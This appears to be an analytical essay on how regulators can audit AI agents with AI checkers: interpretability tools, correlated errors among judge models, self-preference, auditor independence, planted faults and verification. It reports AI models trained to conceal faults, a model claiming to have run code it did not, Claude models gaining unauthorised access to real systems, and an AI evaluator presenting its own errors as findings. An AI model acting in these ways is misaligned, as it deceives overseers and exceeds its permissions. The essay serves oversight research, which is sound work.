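In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and preliminarily estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. (A neuron has two poles because its output can be positive or negative.) These percentages depend on what counts as one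 job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages.

A month later, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes at different times. For example, one neuron in a small Llama model promotes the name "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

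AI did much of the labelling in this research. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe what each one does. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because even a vague label such as "ships" would separate a passage about the *Titanic* from most other writing. In a harder test, the judge model simulated a neuron's strong activity token by token. Replacing the real neuron with this simulation repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair.

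Such labels can be wrong or incomplete. Shone and Dunlap note that an automated description of their "John" neuron doesn't mention John. Cammarata reports that a labelling tool described the *Titanic* neuron as having unrelated functions when it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool had used only the preceding text. Cammarata found the mistake by examining the cases more closely, and a regulator's staff could check a random sample of labels the same way.

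Human auditors could not check every neuron that a large model uses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At one minute per neuron, a person would need almost 4,800 hours, or more than two and a half working years, to check the neurons behind a single token in the largest model. An investigator with a specific question could check far fewer, but a person or a tool would still have to select them.

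In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, relying partly on automated descriptions of the neurons. Comparing a retrained model's neurons with the original's helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Even if the neuron findings hold up, a regulator will still need AI to write most of the descriptions.

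### Newer tools

The tools released since AuditBench's first results also rely heavily on AI. In 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into sentences. On a test that required fully investigating a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the alternatives and could succeed without the training data, whereas the only human team without training data in the 2025 exercise failed.

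In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to report on themselves. They planted known behaviours in many copies of a model and trained one small add-on that made every copy state what it had learned. The add-on also worked on models retrained in very different ways and achieved the best results so far on AuditBench. But a regulator that used it would have to decide whether to trust a model's reports about itself.

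A simpler idea is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes a method that focuses on the largest differences between the two versions' weights or activity. The method did much better than earlier ones on AuditBench's document-trained models but hardly improved on the baseline for the conversation-trained models. The hardest models for AuditBench's agent were conversation-trained.

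### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its workings that researchers can interpret, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. But they also trained their models not to admit the fault, and a model with an accidental fault might lack that training. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a model whose trainers deliberately concealed its fault may be harder to catch than one that developed the fault by accident.

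The auditors also had more information than a regulator would. The AuditBench agent was instructed to identify a planted behaviour, so it didn't have to decide whether one existed. A regulator's auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find and when to stop looking.

The choice of judge model can also change the score. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* had three judge models compare the same set of findings from an AI auditor with 24 faults that experts had identified. One judge found exact matches for 20 of the faults, another for 19 and the third for 17. With partial matches included, the totals were 23 or 24. So a gap of ten percentage points between two auditors may mean little if different judges scored them. The researchers checked every exact match behind their main result by hand and found no mistakes. This is practical for a few dozen matches but much harder for AuditBench's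 11,648 runs.

Some researchers have begun to test their tools on natural faults. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines an open Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The team's ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, although other researchers had found it through a large automated search. Kane and colleagues then retrained only a small, random fraction of the adjustable weights on examples of the behaviour. They expected a model to learn the behaviour from less training if it already had the tendency.

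When only 5% of those weights could change, the Qwen model showed the false claims 64% as strongly as when all of them could. It showed no sign of two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, and the large search had found no evidence of them either. The method can therefore reveal a fault without the prompt that triggers it. But an auditor has to suspect the fault first to write the examples, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses faults or raises false alarms.

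Audits have also missed other natural faults that were discovered later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being evaluated without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. These tests make the company more likely to catch the same faults in its next model, but they can't show how many other faults its audits still miss.

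## Whether an AI checker misses the same faults as the system it checks

Adding a second AI auditor helps a regulator only if it catches faults that the first one missed. The same problem arises with a single AI checker, because many of the faults it has to find are ones the system under review failed to notice in its own work.

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices and should stop any that a supplier has sent twice. It misses a share pA of these duplicates. An AI checker that reviews the same invoices misses a share pB. The chance that both miss a given duplicate is

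P(both miss) = pA pB + r √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the joint miss rate if the agent and the checker fail independently. The second is the extra that comes from failing on the same invoices.

If the agent and the checker each miss 10% of duplicates, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their misses. This joint miss rate is 1% when r = 0 and about 5% when r = 0.44. When r = 1 it is 10%, and the checker adds nothing because it misses every duplicate that the agent missed.

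The agent misses 100 of 1,000 duplicates. A checker whose misses are independent of the agent's would catch 90 of those 100, but one whose misses have a correlation of 0.44 with the agent's would catch only about 50. Both checkers would catch 900 of the 1,000 overall, so a regulator that tested them on all the duplicates would see no difference between them. It has to compare their results on the 100 duplicates the agent missed.

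### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such correlations among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "a man is playing a guitar" implies that he is playing an instrument, contradicts his being asleep, and leaves open whether he is famous. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

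The models got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry the same information as the panel. For k judges it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes, of which the first five judges provide 1.96. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, about 2.6, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

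The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a regulator would need items with known answers to find out which judge is best.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%). A regulator that treated unanimous answers as almost certainly correct would have been wrong about one time in eleven.

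Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Errors from two models in the same family were only slightly more correlated than errors from models in different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

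Panels of people scored higher, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels at a time from the 100 that people had given each item. But the correct answer was the majority label among those same 100, so a mistake that most people made would not have counted as an error. The comparison therefore favors people, by an amount that can't be determined from these data.

Some of the models' shared errors were also debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

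### From sentence puzzles to audits

Labelling a pair of sentences is very different from investigating an agent. Kohli also tried a task closer to a judge model's ordinary work, in which the judges picked the better of two answers to a user's request. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, but the judges' errors were still highly correlated, with a correlation of 0.44 and an effective number of votes of 1.99. Kohli acknowledges that all these tasks offered a fixed choice of answers and that correlations may differ in open-ended work.

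An auditor also chooses what to look into, so chance plays a larger role. Copies of the same AI auditor can investigate differently, which partly explains why combining many runs helped in Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise. But repeated runs can also miss the same behaviour, as when the basic AuditBench agent missed one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs. AuditBench used the same auditor model throughout, so it can't show whether a different company's model would have missed the same behaviours.

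The low number of effective votes also matters less if the regulator isn't taking a vote. Effective votes measure how much extra judges improve a panel's average, but a regulator searching for faults can investigate whenever any checker objects. At least one of Kohli's judges was right on 949 of the 1,000 items, while the majority was right on 720.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that no method of combining the answers can recover all the correct ones found across the models without outside information.

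An audit sometimes provides that outside information. If one of nine judge models reports that the agent paid an invoice twice, an inspector can check the bank records to see whether it is right, even if the other eight disagree. Following up every such report means more false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 records, one judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% wrongly flagged 999 of them. Nine such judges could wrongly flag almost 9,000 if their false alarms never coincided. The total would be lower if they tended to wrongly flag the same records, so correlated errors would help the regulator here.

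### Better models can have more similar errors

Kohli's panel had only nine models, most of which newer models have since overtaken. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

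| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low baseline, because many questions include one wrong answer that is more tempting than the rest. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design.

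Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of these shared errors. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer and appear to share an error. But such mistakes can't easily explain why accurate models were also more alike when they rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs. Kim and colleagues compared those ratings with their own hand labels for a sample of the pairs, although such labels are matters of opinion.

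A regulator can't always spot related models by their names. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

They also had one model act as judge, using its own answers as the key for marking another's. If both choose the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. But they understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake. A regulator that kept an old model as its judge could therefore record more and more correct answers as faults as the systems it reviewed improved.

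Kim and colleagues used the CV ratings to simulate 20 firms that each invited the top quarter of applicants to interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no invitation (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Many of them may have been poor candidates whom any recruiter would have turned down. But a regulator could not treat a second model's agreement with the rejections as independent confirmation that they were fair.

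### Judges that favour their own work

An AI checker may also recognise a fault and still score the work too leniently because it produced that work itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng call this self-preference, which occurs when a model scores its own output above that of others although people consider them equally good. Human ratings are essential to this comparison, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better.

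Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

The size of the effect varies with the task. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models judge short stories and found that they only slightly favoured stories from their own model family. *Self-Attribution Bias*, which provides the evidence closest to auditing, reports that models often rate an action as less risky when they have just taken it than when they judge the same action in a neutral setting.

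A regulator can reduce this bias fairly easily by using a different model as the judge. The two models can still miss the same faults, since Kohli found high correlations between models from different companies. A model might also deliberately judge another leniently, and tests on ordinary faults would do little to reveal this.

AI evaluators can also misjudge their own methods. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In an audit, the developer would have been blamed for the evaluator's mistake. A later round of tests included newer models, but none of the six met the standard that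 Epoch expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes usually treat auditors as either independent or not, depending on whether they have an interest in the result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that this is too crude when the auditor is an AI agent. An outside firm with no financial stake in a system may still check it with the model the system is built on. The paper proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

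| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools or hosting | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organisation pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, if it invents records before anyone secures them |
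| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, with enforceable access | No learned component | Only somebody who has broken into the secure hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator that borrows the developer's own model as its checker would get a 0, no matter how strong its legal powers are. If the developer won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

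The reasoning is that one weakness is enough to produce an undeserved pass. A captured auditor can approve any system, a checker with the same blind spots as the system will miss the same faults, and falsified records will mislead even an honest auditor with a good checker. The lowest grade is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't measure how many faults an audit will find.

A readable rule engine can earn the top grade for shared components because it has no learned part in common with the system, but the two can still share a source of error. If the engine and the agent read invoices through the same software connection, and it cuts long files short, both will miss whatever was on the last page. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a web-page monitoring company that found 74 copies ending exactly at its software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Nobody had tampered with these records, but they were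 incomplete. The proposal therefore asks auditors to state separately what each record covers.

### Percentages that rest on assumptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an imaginary agent that checks a company's purchases. In one arrangement, an internal audit team uses a second agent built on the same family of models as the first and reads logs that the provider controls. For the two kinds of fault that leave a trace in the logs, they calculate that this audit has a 5.9% chance of finding and reporting a fault that the first agent missed. For the other two kinds, which include an operator rewriting the logs, the chance is zero.

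Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the 5.9% from two assumed values rather than observing it in an audit. They assumed that 90% of the checker's misses shared a cause with the agent's, which leaves the checker a 9.9% chance of catching what the agent missed. They also assumed that the internal team would report 60% of what it caught, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%. When they varied the two assumptions over a plausible range, the result fell between 2.0% and 15.7%. The calculation leaves out false alarms and anything the human team might find by itself.

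An outside firm with a different company's model, a rule engine and tamper-proof records does much better, with at least a 77.3% chance of catching each kind of fault. This also assumes that only 5% of the misses have a common cause, the top of the range that an engineering standard expects for diverse electronic equipment. Using 46%, the value that Ghanem and Al-Bander derive from the correlation in Kohli's panel, lowers that minimum chance to 45.8%. They call the transfer from judge panels to audits "indicative, not established".

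The zero for rewritten logs is better supported, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of correlation. If an operator can change the only record without leaving a trace, no checker can detect the change from that record.

The calculations also show a problem with using the lowest grade alone. An internal team with a different model and secure records gets a 1 overall, because it belongs to the organisation it is auditing. An audit with a 2 in every respect gets a 2 overall but does worse in the calculation, with 45.8% against 51.6% for the worst kind of fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. That seems right, since nobody has established that a 2 for control is worth as much as a 2 for shared components.

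### Whether some faults escape every checker

The same calculation implies that adding similar checkers soon stops helping. It divides missed faults into those that every checker with the shared components will miss and those that each checker misses independently. Extra checkers can catch only the second kind. If each checker misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44, as two effective votes from nine judges would imply, the first kind makes up 4.6% of all faults. No number of such checkers could bring the joint miss rate below that.

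Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, objected that 4.6% is only the highest floor consistent with the data, because the correlation between two checkers doesn't determine what a third would miss. If faults range gradually from easy to hard, and checkers miss the same ones because those are harder for all checkers, one checker would still miss 10% and two would still both miss 4.9%. But three would all miss 3.2%, nine would all miss 0.9%, and the rate would keep falling towards zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and now describe their floor as an upper bound.

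Kohli's results allow a rough test of the two explanations, because that panel had nine judges. Their average error rate was 32.5%. If they were all equally accurate and the fixed floor were real, all nine should have been wrong on about 16% of the items and right on about 12%. If difficulty varied gradually instead, all nine should have been wrong on just under 5% and right on about 29%. They were actually all wrong on 5.1% and all right on about 29%.

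This is good evidence against a high floor for sentence puzzles, but Kohli deliberately chose items that ranged from clear to highly disputed. Audits may be different, because a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice might fool every model in a family for the same reason, and adding more models from that family would not help catch it. To find out, researchers would have to give panels of at least three checkers the same planted faults and count how many faults all the checkers miss.

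### Human teams that failed together

If checkers miss the same faults partly because those faults are hard, separate teams of people should have the same problem. Software engineers investigated this long before language models existed. They had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

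In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases.

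They then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would produce if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

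The students hadn't copied from each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first identified all involved programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. A competent person can easily make these mistakes alone. The student with the most experience of such systems also wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

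Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers could not calculate the benefit of voting by assuming independence, but they did not conclude that voting was useless. They had tested one fairly small problem, mostly with students who had little professional experience. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that minor changes to programmers' working conditions would probably do little to reduce shared failures.

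So replacing an AI checker with a second human team would not guarantee independence either. Combining people with AI may work better, because people and AI don't always find the same things difficult. In the genetics task described earlier, five AI models all detected the missing samples that expert reviewers had overlooked. Any one of the five would have been enough there.

A regulator can measure how often a particular combination of checkers fails together by giving each of them the same planted faults. This works for common failures but is impractical for very rare ones. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a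 person and an AI checker both miss the same fault less than once in a million faults would take three million planted faults, and the person would have to look for every one.

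## Whether people can verify what an AI checker reports

A regulator can often confirm a reported fault by reproducing it, without having to trust the AI auditor that reported it. If the auditor reports that a shop's agent revealed a customer's address, staff can give the agent the same instructions in a copy of the same software and see whether it reveals the address again. Language models vary from run to run, so one rerun without the fault proves little. But if the fault appears in a tenth of runs, staff who repeat the scenario 30 times have a 96% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰).

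A rerun cannot confirm a report that there are no faults. The only sure way to check such a report is to read every transcript the auditor examined.

Confirming a fault isn't always simple either. Staff can reproduce what an agent did and still disagree about whether it was a fault. AISI's judge model, for example, flagged sabotage where human reviewers saw a reasonable choice. But staff at least have a specific action to discuss.

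### Reading 115 transcripts out of 10,000

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 transcripts, and 20 of them contain a real fault. An AI checker catches 75% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the sound transcripts, so it flags 15 faulty transcripts and about 100 sound ones. At five minutes each, people can read all 115 in less than ten hours, with most of that time spent on false alarms. If they read carefully, they end up with 15 confirmed faults and no false accusations.

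The other five faults are among the 9,885 unflagged transcripts, which nobody has read. If staff read 300 of these at random and find no faults, then by the rule of three up to about 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still be faulty. That is roughly 99 transcripts, compared with the 15 faults the regulator has confirmed.

The sample was also likely to be clean, because 300 random transcripts had a 14% chance of including any of the five missed faults. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would have to read about 4,500 transcripts, which would take some 370 hours.

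The checker's overall accuracy does not show this. The checker classifies almost 99% of the transcripts correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time. A regulator should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

### Planting faults to measure a checker

One way to estimate the miss rate is to mix transcripts with planted faults into the set being checked. Software engineers have known about this idea since at least 1972, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program and counting how many the testers found.

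If the checker finds 30 of 40 planted faults, its estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. Dividing the 15 confirmed faults by 0.75 gives an estimated total of 20. The two ends of the interval give totals of 25 and 17, so the checker has probably missed between two and ten faults, which is a much more useful estimate than an upper limit of 99. The real uncertainty is somewhat wider, because luck also affects how many of the real faults the checker catches.

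But the estimate holds only if the checker finds real faults about as easily as planted ones. Testing it on 40 planted leaks of customer data doesn't measure how well it spots invented reviews. The agent in AuditBench succeeded in 51% of its runs on one group of models and 22% on another. If the checker caught 22% of faults, 15 confirmed faults would imply a total of about 68.

Planting 400 faults instead of 40 would narrow the interval for the catch rate to about 71% to 79%, but it wouldn't make the planted faults more like real ones. A regulator would do better to plant several kinds of fault and report the catch rate for each. It should also make the planted transcripts hard to tell from the others, since a checker might catch them just because they look artificial.

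### Correcting a judge's scores

A regulator may want to know how often a system fails, perhaps to compare a new version with the old one. The share of transcripts the checker flags is not a usable estimate of this. In the example, the checker flags 1.15% of transcripts, almost six times the true fault rate of 0.2%.

The correction is simple if the regulator knows the checker's catch rate c and false-alarm rate a. With a true fault rate of p, the share of transcripts that the checker flags is q = cp + a(1 − p), so

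p = (q − a) / (c − a).

With the figures above, this gives (0.0115 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01), or about 0.2%, which is right. But the result depends heavily on a, the false-alarm rate. Staff would have estimated 34 faults in the 10,000 transcripts if they had measured it as 0.9% instead of 1%, and seven if they had measured it as 1.1%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds a judge's catch and false-alarm rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. People still have to label some outputs to measure those rates. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), comparing two systems is even harder because a correction that works for one model's outputs may not work for another's. If a new version writes in a style that triggers more false alarms, it will look worse than the old one even if its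 behaviour hasn't changed.

AISI's statistical framework for judge models deals with this kind of problem. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the result of several influences, some from the answer and some from whoever graded it. A simple version is

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × (grader × model),

where φ is an underlying quality rating that the method converts into a score from 1 to 10. If β₁ is clearly different from zero, the AI grades more strictly or more generously than people do. If β₃ is, the AI favours or penalises a particular model, which might be its own. Adding a term for length shows whether it prefers long answers.

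The method gives a range of plausible values for each effect, so it can separate a consistent bias from random disagreement. A regulator can correct for consistent bias, and random disagreement averages out over enough answers. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they don't show how biased real judge models are. To find out, a regulator would need people to grade some of the same answers as the AI.

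### Tracing a label back to the transcript

AISI and Meridian Labs have also built Inspect Scout, software to help people check a judge model's work. It runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts at once. A scanner can be a keyword search or a judge model with written instructions. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions scanners for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

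AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts in one case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has used AI reviewers to search its own transcripts for cheating.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, explain how to validate a scanner, using refusals in hacking tests as their example. They first searched for the phrases "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals worded differently. They then instructed a judge model to use four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and labelled a quarter of their data by hand for comparison.

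The judge model scored 0.998 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The paper introduces GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes this score to Sonnet 4. This discrepancy matters because the paper advises evaluators to revalidate the whole scanner whenever they change its model.

The hand check also revealed that some models had given up, claiming that the task was unsolvable. The definitions did not cover this behaviour, so the researchers had to rewrite one category to include it. An evaluator who had looked only at the scanner's totals would not have known about it.

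Several of the paper's recommendations would suit a regulator. Scanners sometimes report text that isn't in the transcript, so evaluators should make them cite the relevant lines. People should label transcripts before seeing the scanner's answers, and include some that it didn't flag. If a behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample, evaluators can write artificial examples. How many transcripts people need to label remains an open question. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so a near-perfect score on them doesn't mean a scanner would do as well with deception.

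AISI's newer tool, Transect, is for single runs so long that a reviewer could get lost in them. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on an agent that used almost 13 million tokens to write a machine-learning paper. Helper agents it had launched produced 89% of those tokens. The tool places recorded events, such as messages from the human operator, on the same timeline as a judge model's labels, and links every label to the passage it describes.

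The judge assigned one main label to each of the lead agent's 580 outputs and marked only two as "hypothesising". A reviewer can open those two passages and check whether the label fits. But the reviewer has no link to a hypothesis the judge overlooked, perhaps because it appeared briefly in an output labelled "reflecting". Pilditch and colleagues therefore call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

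The judge labelled each output five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could misread an output the same way every time. The judge and the lead agent were both Claude Opus 4.7, so they may have shared a mistaken idea of what a hypothesis is. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether the labels are right would require comparing them with labels that people produced independently.

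One of the study's clearest findings came from looking up the paper's references in public databases, which didn't depend on those labels. The researchers could not confirm 18 of the 46 references, compared with four of 69 in a paper that human researchers had written on the same problem. A reference missing from the databases may still be real, but a librarian could determine whether each one exists.

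### How much human labelling a judge can replace

If people have to label some outputs anyway, a regulator will want to know how few it can get away with. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit. They consider an evaluator who wants to know how often a model succeeds. A judge model scores a large number of outputs, people score a small random sample, and the evaluator uses that sample to correct the judge:

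estimate = judge's average + average of (human score − judge's score).

The second term removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause. But it comes from a small sample, so it is imprecise when people and the judge often disagree. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Even with unlimited free scores from the judge, each human label is then worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

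labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of sample.

The paper then considers a judge whose scores are correct no more often than the tested model succeeds at its task. Then ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two. A regulator that would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500, however many outputs the judge scores.

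The result assumes yes-or-no scores and tasks that are about as hard to judge as to perform. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit on savings rises to a factor of 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could in principle reduce 1,000 labels to 50. Such a judge may be realistic when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. But a regulator assessing the newest model will often have no judge that is clearly stronger than that model.

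In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings mostly below a factor of two, and often well below it. Savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged weaker ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge and tested model that meet its conditions.

The checker in the earlier example meets them. It is right about 99% of the time, while the agent it checks behaves properly 99.8% of the time. Its ρ² is only about 0.1, so using it to correct a random sample would save about a tenth of the human labels.

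The theorem covers people who label a random sample, but these people read what the checker had flagged, which is why that benefit seems small for a checker that led them to 15 faults in ten hours. Once they have read all 115 flagged items, they are uncertain only about the unflagged ones, so they can estimate the total number of faults with about a quarter of the random reading they would have needed without a checker. A judge model therefore seems to save more work when people use it to choose what to read than when they use its scores in place of their own.

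### Proofs that a small program can check

A regulator can use a mathematical proof to verify that something never happens, even if an AI wrote the proof. The AI writes it in a formal language, and a small conventional program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. People can read the proof checker's code. They don't have to know how the AI found the proof or whether it was trying to mislead them.

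In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in a language called Lean. The proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify.

Nobody has to read the 13 million lines, but a mathematician has to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. She also has to check what the proof assumes, because if Claude had assumed the theorem as an axiom, every later step would still have followed correctly. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this proof uses only Lean's three standard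 axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps.

The same approach now works for a good deal of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

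The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests can find crashes but can't rule them out. Claude proved that 239 such programs would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

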